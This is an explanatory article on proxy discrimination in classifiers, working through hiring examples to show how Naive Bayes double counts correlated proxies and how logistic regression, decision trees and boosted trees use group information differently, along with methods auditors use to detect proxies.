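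Labels can be biased without anyone being prejudiced. Kamiran and Calders describe a hospital survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region seem more anxious. They also describe a case where groups really do differ, but the data leave out the cause. Some borrowers who lose their jobs can rely on their families to help with the mortgage, and if such support is more common in one ethnic group, that group will default less often. Ethnicity would then improve the predictions, but using it would still be unlawful.

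Even if the records are accurate, someone has to decide which reasons for a difference between groups are acceptable. In the admissions example, men's overall admission rate is 22 points higher than women's, and Žliobaitė and colleagues treat 12 of these points as explained by the choice of programme and 10 as discrimination. That division assumes that programme is an acceptable reason for a difference. They accept working hours as a possible reason for a difference in pay but doubt that being a husband or wife is one, because it is so closely tied to a person's sex. In their view, the law or experts in the field have to decide which attributes are acceptable explanations, because this cannot be determined from the data.

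## Why correlated proxies are counted more than once

So far the employer has used only one proxy, address, so the independence assumption has had no effect. Application forms usually contain several proxies. Suppose the form also records which of the town's two secondary schools the applicant attended, Eastfield or Westfield, and that 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 went to Eastfield. Within each group, school is unrelated to address and to ratings. School then helps to predict ratings only because it gives information about the applicant's group, and address already provides most of that information.

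### Shared group membership breaks the assumption

Of the 500 past employees with a good rating, 300 belong to group 1 and 200 to group 0. In group 1, 81% (0.9 × 0.9), or 243 people, live in the north and went to Eastfield, compared with 1%, or 2 people, in group 0. The true share among employees with a good rating is therefore 245 of 500, or 49%. Naive Bayes multiplies the share who live in the north by the share who went to Eastfield (0.58 × 0.58), which gives 34%, or 168 people. Among employees with a poor rating, the true share is 33% and the Naive Bayes estimate is 18%.

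The estimates are too low because both features depend on the group. A well-rated employee from the north belongs to group 1 with a probability of 0.93, and therefore probably went to Eastfield. The covariance of two yes/no features measures the resulting error. It is the share of people who have both features, minus the product of the two separate shares. If the features depend only on the group, their covariance within an outcome class is

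Cov(X1, X2 | Y=y) = a1 × a2 × Var(S | Y=y)

Here a1 is the difference between the two groups in how common X1 is, and a2 is the same difference for X2. The last factor, P(S=1 | y) × P(S=0 | y), is the variance of group membership in the outcome class.

The formula follows from the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance in an outcome class into the average covariance within the groups and the covariance of the group averages. The first part is zero because address and school are unrelated within each group. The group average of X1 is a constant plus a1 × S, and that of X2 is a constant plus a2 × S, so the second part is a1 × a2 times the variance of S. In the example, this gives a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.154, which is the difference between 0.490 and 0.336 and corresponds to a correlation of 0.63.

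The covariance is zero only if one of the features is not a proxy or if everyone in the outcome class belongs to the same group. Two proxies of the same group therefore almost always violate the independence assumption, though weak ones violate it only slightly. If the groups differed by 20 percentage points on each feature, the covariance would be 0.0096 and the correlation about 0.04. If the features are also related within the groups, as address and school would be in most towns, the covariance includes a further term.

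Langley and Sage describe the same pattern in medicine. Some symptoms are more common in older patients whether or not they are ill, so these symptoms are correlated both among the ill and among the healthy. Age corresponds to group membership here.

### From a duplicate to a proxy

The extreme case is a feature that exactly repeats another one. Langley and Sage start with a model of three features. If someone adds a fourth that always agrees with the first, the product for each class becomes

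P(y) × P(x1 | y)² × P(x2 | y) × P(x3 | y)

The first feature now has twice the influence of the others, although the data contain no new information.

Their example is a rule under which a case belongs to class A if it has at least two of three features, and to class B otherwise. Naive Bayes learns this rule perfectly, but if one feature is duplicated, it always misclassifies one of the eight possible cases, however many training examples it has. If all eight cases are equally common, the features have equal weight, and each counts towards A when present and towards B when absent. Duplicating a feature doubles its weight, so a case that has only that feature scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The opposite case, which has only the other two features, also scores zero. The first case belongs to B and the second to A, so any fixed way of breaking ties misclassifies one of them.

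Data preparation can duplicate a feature by accident. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature into one yes/no column per value. Williams (2024), in *Naïve Bayes Classifiers and One-hot Encoding of Categorical Variables*, compared this with the correct treatment on randomly generated probabilities. The two versions chose the same class in most cases, but the probabilities were usually higher with the separate columns. One-hot encoding a feature with two values duplicates it exactly. Separate columns for "north" and "south" would square the likelihood ratio of a northern address, from 1.38 to 1.91, and raise the predicted probability of a good rating from 0.58 to 0.66. The effect would be much smaller for a postcode with hundreds of rare values, because the columns for the districts where a person does not live barely affect the prediction.

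A second proxy for the same group adds more information than an exact duplicate of the first, but less than an independent piece of evidence. A northern address multiplies the odds of a good rating by 1.38. Once the employer knows the address, having attended Eastfield should multiply the odds by only 1.08, but Naive Bayes uses 1.38 again. A third proxy of the same strength should multiply them by only 1.01.

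Suppose the employer also records each applicant's sports club, bank and mobile network, and that each of these has a value shared by 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. Within each group, the five proxies are unrelated to one another and to ratings. However many proxies point to group 1, they can at most establish that the applicant belongs to it. Since 60% of group 1 have good ratings, the correct odds of a good rating never exceed 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Naive Bayes instead multiplies the odds by 1.38 for each proxy that points to group 1, so five such proxies give odds of 5.02.

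| Proxies, all with the value typical of group 1 | Correct probability of a good rating | Naive Bayes probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

"Correct" here means correct for the recorded ratings. If managers rated group 0 unfairly low, both columns reflect that bias, and the second also reflects the effect of double counting.

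Researchers have found the same overconfidence in real applications, especially text classification, where a document has hundreds of correlated words. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that the probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as documents get longer, because additional words do not always add information. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* also attributes the exponential growth of the odds to correlations that compound one another. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* reports that Naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards zero and one, while neural networks and bagged trees (averages of many decision trees) do not have this bias.

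Inflated probabilities do not necessarily change decisions. If the employer has only the five proxies and hires everyone with a probability above 0.5, it hires the applicants who have at least three of the five values typical of group 1. The correct probabilities would lead it to hire the same people. They make up 99.1% of group 1 and 0.9% of group 0, so the decision gap is 0.98 in both cases. The whole gap comes from the proxies, which together give almost complete information about the group.

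### When proxies outvote a test

The result changes when the employer also has evidence about the individual, like the skills test that outweighed address in the earlier example. Let Z be a slightly weaker test that 75% of people with good ratings and 25% of people with poor ratings pass, regardless of their group or proxy values. Passing multiplies the odds of a good rating by 3, and failing divides them by 3.

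With correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, every decision follows the test. Even certain knowledge of the group would multiply or divide the odds by only 1.5, which cannot outweigh a factor of 3. The employer hires those who pass:

- group 1: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55
- group 0: 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45

The decision gap is 0.10, half the gap in the ratings.

In Naive Bayes, each proxy multiplies or divides the odds by 1.38. Proxies that point in opposite directions cancel, so only the surplus in one direction affects the prediction. A surplus of three proxies changes the odds by a factor of 2.63, which is less than the test's factor of 3, so the test still determines the prediction. A surplus of four changes them by a factor of 3.64, which is enough to outweigh the test.

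With three proxies, a surplus of four is impossible, so the gap stays at 0.10. With five, the surplus reaches four only if all five agree, because if one differs the surplus is three. All five point to group 1 for 0.9⁵ = 59.0% of that group, and the employer hires these people even if they fail the test. Almost all the remaining 41.0% have mixed values, and for them the employer follows the test result. The employer hires 0.590 + 0.410 × 0.55 = 0.816 of group 1. In group 0, all five proxies point to group 0 for 59.0% of people, and the employer rejects them even if they pass. It hires 0.410 × 0.45 = 0.184 of group 0, so the gap is 0.63.

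With six proxies, five in agreement are enough to outweigh the test, since five against one leaves a surplus of four. In group 1, 53.1% have all six typical values and 35.4% have exactly five, for a total of 88.6% (calculated before rounding). The test determines the outcome for only the remaining 11.4%. The employer hires 0.886 + 0.114 × 0.55 = 0.949 of group 1 and 0.114 × 0.45 = 0.051 of group 0, a gap of 0.90.

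| Proxies | Agreement needed to outweigh the test | Hired, group 1 | Hired, group 0 | Decision gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.10 | 75% |
| 4 | all 4 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.69 | 65% |
| 5 | all 5 | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0.63 | 66% |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.90 | 62% |

The gap falls slightly from four proxies to five, because five features agree less often than four. But as the number of proxies increases further, the gap approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches 60%, the same values as for a model that uses group membership directly.

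Most of this 0.63 gap is specific to Naive Bayes, unlike the gap of 0.98 from the five proxies alone. The correct probabilities use the same five proxies and the same test and give a gap of 0.10, so double counting accounts for the other 0.53. Double counting also leads to different treatment of people with the same rating. A decision that follows the test hires 75% of people with good ratings in each group, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. With Naive Bayes, that gap is 0.59 with five proxies and 0.89 with six.

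The accuracy column fits a conjecture in *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (Peot, 2013), a 1996 paper that went online later. Peot expected naive models to perform worse as the number of features grows, unless there is a compelling reason to believe that the features are conditionally independent. An employer who collects more data about applicants may therefore make less accurate and more unequal decisions. In this example, the employer could prevent this by dropping some of the proxies or by using a model that fits all its weights together and can make them smaller.

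### Duplicating the test instead

Violations of the independence assumption do not always cause unfairness. Suppose the employer in this example keeps the five proxies but enters the test result twice, once from the examiner and once from a summary sheet that copies it. The two entries are identical, so they violate the assumption more severely than any two proxies do.

Naive Bayes now multiplies the odds by 9 for a pass and divides them by 9 for a fail. Five proxies in agreement give a factor of 5.02, which is too small to outweigh the test, so every decision follows the test again and the gap returns to 0.10. The same happens with six proxies, whose largest factor is 6.94. With seven, the largest factor is 9.58, so the proxies can again outweigh the test.

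The second test entry improves the decisions and removes the excess gap, but it makes the model more overconfident about some applicants. For an applicant who passes and has all five values typical of group 1, the correct probability is 0.82, while Naive Bayes gives 0.94 with one test entry and 0.98 with two.

Double counting therefore widens the gap when it inflates group information relative to information about the individual. The size of the independence violation alone does not reliably predict this effect. If half of each group had good ratings, the covariance between two proxies would rise slightly, from 0.154 to 0.16, because group membership varies most when the groups are equally represented. But every likelihood ratio would be 1, so counting it five times would not change the prediction.

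An auditor therefore has to know which features are correlated, which way they shift each group's scores, and how much independent evidence is available to offset them. Several overlapping measures of skill could protect applicants from overcounted proxies, as the duplicated test does here.

### Why decisions can be right when probabilities are wrong

Naive Bayes often classifies well despite correlated features, which puzzled researchers for years. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) gives the best-known explanation. Zero-one loss counts each wrong decision as one error and ignores how confident the model was. If the true probability of the favourable class is 0.51 and Naive Bayes estimates 0.99, the estimate is very poor but the decision is still optimal. The paper's first theorem generalises this result by showing that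 Naive Bayes decides optimally for a given case exactly when its estimate is on the same side of one half as the true probability.

They illustrate the point with a duplicated feature. There are two equally common classes, a feature A with an exact copy, and a feature C that is independent of A. Let p be the probability of the favourable class given A alone and q the probability given C alone. The correct rule and the Naive Bayes rule choose the favourable class under these conditions:

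- correct: q > 1 − p
- Naive Bayes: q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For a northern address, p is 0.58. The correct rule then requires q to be above 0.42, while Naive Bayes with a duplicated address requires only 0.34, so Naive Bayes misclassifies only northerners whose other evidence puts q between these values. Over all combinations of p and q, the two rules disagree in about a tenth of cases with one duplicate. Further copies would raise this share towards a quarter, at which point the prediction would depend on A alone.

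Domingos and Pazzani also prove that Naive Bayes can learn some rules perfectly despite strong dependence, including rules that require every one of several conditions. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who meet all its criteria. Among rejected applicants, the criteria are not independent, since anyone who meets all but one must fail the last. Naive Bayes still classifies every applicant correctly if all combinations are equally common. But it fails on some rules that require a minimum number of conditions. When a case must have at least 8 of 25 features, for example, the model wrongly accepts cases with 6 or 7.

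Tests on 28 datasets support the theory. Naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1%, against 77.2% for C4.5, a leading decision-tree program of the time. It was more accurate on 19 datasets and less accurate on 9. Many of the datasets contained substantial dependence, but the average amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how Naive Bayes compared with its rivals. Naive Bayes succeeds partly because it has few quantities to estimate, which reduces random error in small samples. In artificial problems it beat C4.5 with up to 1,000 training examples, even though 30% to 35% of its decisions would have remained wrong with unlimited data. Double counting is one source of the error that remains with unlimited data, so collecting more records does not remove it.

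One of their theoretical results is that Naive Bayes is optimal in half the space of possible combinations of true probability and estimated scores, while its probabilities are exactly right in only a vanishingly small part of that space. This result is weaker than it may seem, because with two classes, a rule that chose at random would also agree with the best decision half the time. It shows that a correct decision requires much less than a correct probability, but it is not evidence that correct decisions are likely in a particular application.

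As Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, point out, the argument also leaves open why wrong probabilities do not flip decisions more often. They credit Harry Zhang with the proposal that what matters is how the dependence is distributed between the classes. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky, in *A Pairwise Naïve Bayes Approach to Bayesian Classification*, explain Zhang's theorem, which states that the correct odds are the Naive Bayes odds multiplied by a factor for the dependence:

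correct odds = Naive Bayes odds × dependence factor

For each feature, the dependence factor compares how strongly the related features raise its probability in each class. Among people with good ratings, a northern address raises the probability of having attended Eastfield from 0.58 to 0.84, a factor of 1.46. Among people with poor ratings, the probability rises from 0.42 to 0.79, a factor of 1.87. The dependence factor is 1.46/1.87 = 0.78, which reduces the Naive Bayes odds from 1.91 to the correct 1.48.

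If dependence is equally strong in both classes, the dependence factor is 1 and ignoring it causes no error. Dependences can also cancel across features. For an applicant with three proxies typical of group 1 and two typical of group 0, Naive Bayes gives a probability of 0.58, which is exactly right. When all five proxies are typical of group 1, the errors add up and the dependence factor is 0.30. For an applicant who passes the test, this factor lowers the odds from 15.1 to 4.5, which doesn't change the decision. For one who fails, it lowers them from 1.67 to 0.50, so the decision is to hire under Naive Bayes but to reject under the correct probabilities.

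Kuncheva (2006) proves in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features* that Naive Bayes decides optimally with two yes/no features if the classes are equally common and the features have the same covariance in both. The employer's data with only address and school meet these conditions exactly, with a covariance of 0.154 among people with good ratings and among people with poor ones. The guarantee fails if the classes are not equally common or there is a third feature. In simulations with three features, two equally common classes and equal covariances, Naive Bayes made at least one suboptimal decision in about 57% of 10,000 random problems. This rose to about 92% when the covariances could differ between classes. The increase in the error rate was often small, averaging 1.6 percentage points with equal covariances and 5.6 without that restriction.

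More dependence between features does not always mean more error. Kuncheva and Hoare, in *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features*, note that Naive Bayes is optimal when all features are independent and also when each can be derived from any other, because in the second case there is effectively only one feature. The employer's difficulty arises between these extremes, where one set of features is redundant but the test is not.

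Kupervasser offers a different defence in *The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes*, which is that Naive Bayes has the smallest average error in its probabilities if nothing is known about the correlations and all possible patterns of correlation are equally likely. This argument is reasonable for someone with no information about how the features are related, but anyone who knows that several features are proxies for the same group has such information. The covariance formula gives the direction of the correlation and, if the group differences are known, its size.

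### Where the defence does not apply

Domingos and Pazzani's argument covers decisions made at a probability threshold of 0.5, with equal costs for both kinds of error, and they leave unequal costs to future work. A bank that loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan will require a higher probability of repayment, such as 0.7, and an estimate on the correct side of 0.5 may be on the wrong side of that threshold. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) state in *Beta calibration* that optimal decisions under changing costs or class shares require well-calibrated probabilities.

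For the employer with five proxies and no test, double counting made no difference at a threshold of 0.5. If the employer raises the threshold to 0.7 and uses the correct probabilities, it hires nobody, since none exceeds 0.60, and the decision gap is zero. Naive Bayes gives a probability of 0.72 to applicants with four typical values and 0.83 to those with five. Using these probabilities, the employer hires 91.9% of group 1 and 0.05% of group 0, so the whole gap of 0.92 comes from double counting.

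Many organisations also use scores to rank people. Stephens and colleagues give the example of health costs, where about 1% of patients may account for about 30% of the spending. Few classifiers are accurate enough to place anyone in such a small group, so the useful measure is a patient's risk relative to other patients. Even if every score is too extreme, the ranking is still correct as long as the scores are in the right order. Zhang and Su, in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, found that Naive Bayes ranked cases better than C4.4, a decision-tree method designed to estimate probabilities.

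When proxies outweigh individual evidence, they change the ranking of applicants. An applicant who fails the test and has all five proxy values typical of group 1 has a correct probability of a good rating of 0.33, but Naive Bayes gives 0.63. For an applicant who passes and has all five values typical of group 0, the correct probability is 0.67, but Naive Bayes gives 0.37. Naive Bayes therefore ranks the applicant who failed above the one who passed.

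The usual correction for overconfident probabilities cannot reverse this ranking. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* tests two such corrections, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which map each score to a new probability using a curve that never decreases. Such a curve could bring the 0.83 from the five proxies back to 0.60, which would prevent the mistaken hires at a threshold of 0.7. But it cannot move a lower score above a higher one, so the applicant who passed the test can at best tie with the one who failed.

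## How linear and tree models use the same proxies

To rank the applicant who passed the test above the one who failed, the employer needs a model that weights features differently. Logistic regression and decision trees use the same features as Naive Bayes, but the influence they give a proxy depends on the other features in the data. This removes most of the double counting. But the proxies still carry group information, and in some data these models can recover the group more completely than Naive Bayes can.

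### Separate and joint weights

Logistic regression, like Naive Bayes, computes the log-odds as a constant plus one term per feature. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compare the two as a matched pair because they differ only in how they are fitted. Naive Bayes calculates its terms from counts, while logistic regression searches for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

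With address as the only feature, Naive Bayes and logistic regression give the same predictions. In both, a northern address adds 0.32 to the log-odds and a southern one subtracts 0.32. With five proxies, Naive Bayes is therefore equivalent to adding five one-feature logistic regressions and counting the prior once. Each regression is fitted without the other four proxies.

In a joint fit, the average predicted probability among people with a given feature value must equal their actual share of good ratings. Naive Bayes can violate this condition. With the five proxies and no test, it gives northerners an average predicted probability of 74%, although only 58% of them have a good rating. Logistic regression lowers this average to 58% by shrinking the weights of all five proxies.

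The table compares the models on the five proxies and the test Z, assuming enough data for chance errors to be negligible. Each weight is the amount a feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Correct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each proxy | 0.32 | 0.09 | varies with the others |
| Weight of the test | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Effect on the odds of five proxies for group 1 | × 5.02 | × 1.58 | × 1.50 |
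| Probability for someone with these proxies who fails | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Decision gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In logistic regression, the five proxies together can shift the log-odds by only 0.46, too little to outweigh the test, so the employer hires exactly those who pass. The model has to give the fifth proxy as much weight as the first, so it slightly overstates the effect of five agreeing proxies and slightly understates the effect of a three-to-two split, but neither error changes a decision.

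Data on 1,000 past employees would give a fairly good estimate of the five proxies' combined weight but would hardly show which of them matters. The typical chance error in each proxy's weight would be about 0.11, which is more than the weight itself, while the error in the sum would be about 0.09. If two proxies are exact copies, how the weight is split between them depends on the fitting method. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, can split the weight evenly, while lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, may give either copy a weight of zero. An auditor who finds a tiny weight on address therefore cannot conclude that group information plays no role in the model.

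### More data and fewer data

With unlimited data, logistic regression cannot have a higher error than Naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan prove this for the version of logistic regression that minimises the number of wrong decisions, which approaches the best linear classifier. In the employer's data, for example, logistic regression is 75% accurate with five proxies and the test, while Naive Bayes is 66% accurate with the same features.

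However, Naive Bayes may approach its own final error with far fewer records. The number it needs can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. In experiments on 15 datasets, Naive Bayes often did better with few records, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as records were added. The exceptions were mainly small datasets. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington report further experiments and simulations that cast doubt on this split between few and many records.

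The fast rate is guaranteed if the features are conditionally independent and most of them help predict the outcome. Several proxies for one group are not conditionally independent. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture, the two methods produce identical classifiers in the limit when independence holds. If they still disagree on a very large dataset, that is a sign of dependence between features.

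An employer with only 50 records might reasonably prefer Naive Bayes for its accuracy, but with more records, only logistic regression would come closer to following the test.

### What a tree gains from a second proxy

A decision tree divides people into branches, one feature at a time, and predicts from the share of favourable outcomes in each final branch, or leaf. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) describes how the usual programs grow a tree by choosing, at each step, the feature that makes the resulting branches purest. ID3 and C4.5 measure purity with entropy, and CART uses the Gini criterion. One version of the Gini criterion is the chance that two people drawn at random from a branch have different outcomes.

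For the employer's 1,000 past employees, this chance is 0.500, and splitting them by address lowers it to 0.487. Among northerners, splitting by school lowers it only from 0.487 to 0.484. Among northerners who went to Eastfield, splitting by sports club lowers it by less than 0.0001. Sports club is still useful only where address and school point to different groups, and there it helps as much as address did at the start.

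The test lowers the chance from 0.500 to 0.375, almost ten times the reduction from address, so the tree splits on the test first. Any later splits on proxies change the probabilities but not the decisions, because the true share of good ratings is at least 0.67 in every leaf of people who passed and at most 0.33 in every leaf of people who failed. The tree therefore hires those who pass, and the gap is again 0.10.

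This also assumes enough data. If a tree split the 1,000 records on all six features, the proxies would be divided three to two in 40 of the leaves, each with about two people. Decisions in those leaves would depend largely on chance, although the leaves hold only 8% of the people. Practitioners avoid such small leaves by limiting the tree's depth or requiring a minimum number of people per leaf.

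Neither model follows the test at every threshold. Suppose the employer requires a probability of 0.76. Passing the test alone gives only 0.75, so an applicant also needs at least three proxies that point to group 1. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a fully grown tree would then all hire 54.5% of group 1 and 0.4% of group 0. Double counting causes none of this 0.54 gap, and replacing Naive Bayes with either of the other models would not reduce it.

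### Weights that absorb a missing variable

Joint fitting accounts only for features that are in the data. If the employer removes the group, its effect shifts to whatever correlates with it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for linear regression it has a simple formula. Suppose the outcome depends on a legitimate feature x and on the group s:

y = a + b × x + g × s + e

Here b is the effect of x, g is the effect of group membership, and e is noise unrelated to either. A regression of y on x alone has the slope Cov(x, y) / Var(x). Substituting the equation for y gives

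Cov(x, y) = b × Var(x) + g × Cov(x, s)

and dividing by Var(x) gives the weight that the regression assigns to x:

b + g × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

The extra term disappears only if the group has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with x. Collecting more data does not reduce it. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) uses the same argument to explain why leaving out a sensitive feature can turn the features correlated with it into proxies.

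Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an invented example with ten people. Their salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. Immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6. A regression without immigrant status gives salary = 602 + 128 × education. The covariance between education and immigrant status is −0.65 and the variance of education is 11.61, so leaving out immigrant status adds −500 × (−0.65 / 11.61) ≈ 28 to the education coefficient. Part of the penalty for being an immigrant becomes a penalty for having little education, which also affects natives. A native with one year of education is predicted to earn 730 instead of 1,100.

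Žliobaitė concludes that removing the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination. In this example, removing it inflates the weight on education but does not widen the overall gap. Natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average in the data, and 333 more in the model's predictions. Education at its true value of 100 a year would account for 260 of that 333, and the remaining 73 is the part of the penalty that the model still applies through education.

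Naive Bayes has this bias in every weight, whether or not the group is in the data. If the employer adds group membership as a feature, the weights of the five proxies in logistic regression fall from 0.09 to zero, because the proxies add no information about ratings once the group is known. The proxies' weights in Naive Bayes stay at 0.32.

### Combinations that reveal the group

A model that fits its features jointly can also use a feature that is useless as a proxy by itself. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, mention the general case, in which one feature is uncorrelated with the group but adding it to another feature reproduces the group exactly.

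Suppose all men in a country do a year of military service before university, so women start at 18 and men at 19. Courses last three, four or five years, and each length is equally common for both sexes. Women then graduate at 21 to 23 and men at 22 to 24. Age at graduation is a weak proxy for sex and course length alone is not a proxy, but together they identify sex exactly, because age at graduation minus course length is always 18 for women and 19 for men.

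Now suppose there are equally many men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women get good ratings, whatever course they took. Naive Bayes gives course length no weight. With a separate probability for each age, it predicts 0.6 for graduates aged 24, 0.4 for those aged 21 and 0.5 for the rest. An employer that hires everyone above 0.5 hires a third of the men and no women, a gap of 0.33 in hiring rates. Logistic regression gives age a positive weight and course length an equal negative one, which recovers sex exactly. The employer then hires all the men and no women, a gap of 1. Accuracy rises from 53% to 60%, so an employer that chose the more accurate model would choose the one with the larger gap.

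A weighted sum cannot represent some combinations of features. Suppose a company has an east and a west plant, each with a day and a night shift, and all four shifts have the same number of workers. Members of group 1 work days in the east and nights in the west, and members of group 0 do the reverse, so half of each plant and half of each shift belong to group 1. The group is the exclusive-or of plant and shift, the same pattern for which linear models had an sAUC of 0.5 in Tschantz's example.

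If 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have good ratings, then half the people in each plant and on each shift have one. Naive Bayes and plain logistic regression give both features zero weight and predict 0.5 for everyone, so the decision gap is zero. A tree that splits on plant and then on shift has four leaves, each with a good-rating share of 0.6 or 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, it gives the favourable decision to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Logistic regression would do the same if the analyst added a term for the combination of plant and shift.

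Standard tree programs may miss this pattern because they are greedy. They choose each split for its immediate benefit, and neither feature helps until the tree has split on the other. A program that requires some improvement at each step would stop before making any split. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) shows that when the two relevant features are hidden among many others, a tree that chooses splits by correlation may grow exponentially large before it does better than guessing. For numerical features, *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) finds that the first split falls in a random place, so a greedy tree with two levels almost always makes mistakes. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) shows that the difficulty extends to ensembles of greedy trees when there are many features.

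*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a method that looks one step ahead, judging each possible first split by how well a greedy tree would do after it. The paper proves that this method can find an exclusive-or pattern that an ordinary greedy tree misses because it uses all its splits on other, weakly predictive features. A better search method can therefore increase the decision gap if the pattern it finds identifies the group.

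An exact exclusive-or is fragile, and real data will seldom contain one. If 70% of the people in each plant worked days, group 1 would make up 70% of the east plant and 30% of the west plant. Plant would then be an ordinary proxy that any of the models could use, and a greedy tree could split first on plant and then on shift.

A more flexible model may rely less on a particular proxy. Tschantz describes a group attribute that equals the product of two features, and a third feature that equals this product plus noise. A linear model may use the third feature as a noisy proxy, while a model that can multiply may ignore it and compute the group exactly from the first two. Removing the third feature would affect the linear model but hardly change the other.

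### Boosted trees

Lenders and insurers often use boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. This limits double counting, because a second proxy can only help with errors that remain after the first. Trees with at least two levels can also use combinations of features. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, is among the best performers in credit scoring. The paper also warns that the usual measures of feature importance do not capture interactions between features, so a list of the most important features could miss a proxy formed by a combination of them.

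Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compare XGBoost with generalized linear models, which insurers traditionally use to predict the number and size of claims. On two insurance datasets, XGBoost was more accurate but had larger disparities. When they removed sex from the data, small differences between customers could lead to particularly large differences in the XGBoost prices. They measured this by matching each customer with the most similar other customer and dividing the difference in price by the difference in their characteristics.

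Boonen and colleagues attribute the unevenness to XGBoost using interactions between the remaining features as a substitute for sex. This fits the fact that the XGBoost model with access to sex had smoother prices. But trees always produce prices that change in steps, and the measure does not show whether the steps follow sex. Testing how well the prices predict sex would be a more direct check.

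*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs this kind of check on XGBoost. It trains other models, which it calls inspectors, to predict the group from the main model's inputs, its outputs, or both, and compares their AUCs. The inspectors are logistic regressions, so in the two-plant example an inspector given only the inputs would do no better than chance. An inspector given the output of a tree that had found the pattern would identify the group perfectly. Auditors who use simple inspectors therefore need to test the outputs as well as the inputs.

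Both linear and tree models can produce group disparities even when group membership is not an input. *KAISEN* (2026), on clinical risk models, and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), on lending, both report disparities for logistic regression and boosted trees.

### Finding the proxy inside the model

Omitted-variable bias suggests a test for proxies, in which an auditor fits a model with and without the group and checks whether a feature's weight changes. Tschantz traces this approach at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The test correctly identifies the proxies in the employer's logistic regression, where the weights of all five fall to zero when the group is added. It would not detect any proxies in Naive Bayes, because adding the group never changes the other features' weights.

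The test can also mislead when two features are equally good predictors. In Tschantz's example, ridge regression gives a feature a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when an equally good copy is present. Each feature then looks like a proxy for the other, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which one is the proxy.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examine a test for auditors who know a company's prices but not its model. The auditor regresses the prices on rating factors, once with the protected attribute and once without it, and tests whether a factor's coefficient changes. The standard calculation treats the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so their errors are correlated and largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Ignoring this overstates the uncertainty in the change. Applied to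 premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois, the standard test flagged no company. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the threshold for a finding of proxy discrimination.

Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration because the data describe zip codes instead of individuals and the protected attribute is an estimate. The results also depend on the choice of rating factors. If a price were an exact weighted sum of the factors in the regression, adding the protected attribute could not change any coefficient, no matter how much group information the weights contained.

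Yeom and colleagues look inside a linear model for groups of terms that act as a proxy together. They define a component as any part of the model's weighted sum, including fractions of individual terms:

P = α1 × β1 × X1 + … + αn × βn × Xn, with each α between 0 and 1

The β are the model's weights. A component's association is its squared correlation with the sensitive attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The model uses a proxy if some component exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures.

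A Naive Bayes score is also a weighted sum, so the definition applies to both of the employer's models. In both models, each proxy alone has an association of 0.64 with the group, and the five together have an association of 0.90. Their joint influence is 0.10 in logistic regression and 0.55 in Naive Bayes. The associations are equal because the proxies carry the same group information into any model, but their influence is greater in Naive Bayes because it double counts that information.

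Yeom and colleagues search all possible components by solving an optimisation problem. The exact problem can be hard to solve, so they also give an approximate version that finds every proxy but can also flag components that are not proxies. They trained a linear model with 90 variables to predict violent crime, using data on 1,994 US communities. The strongest association between any single variable and the communities' racial composition was 0.73. A component made of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

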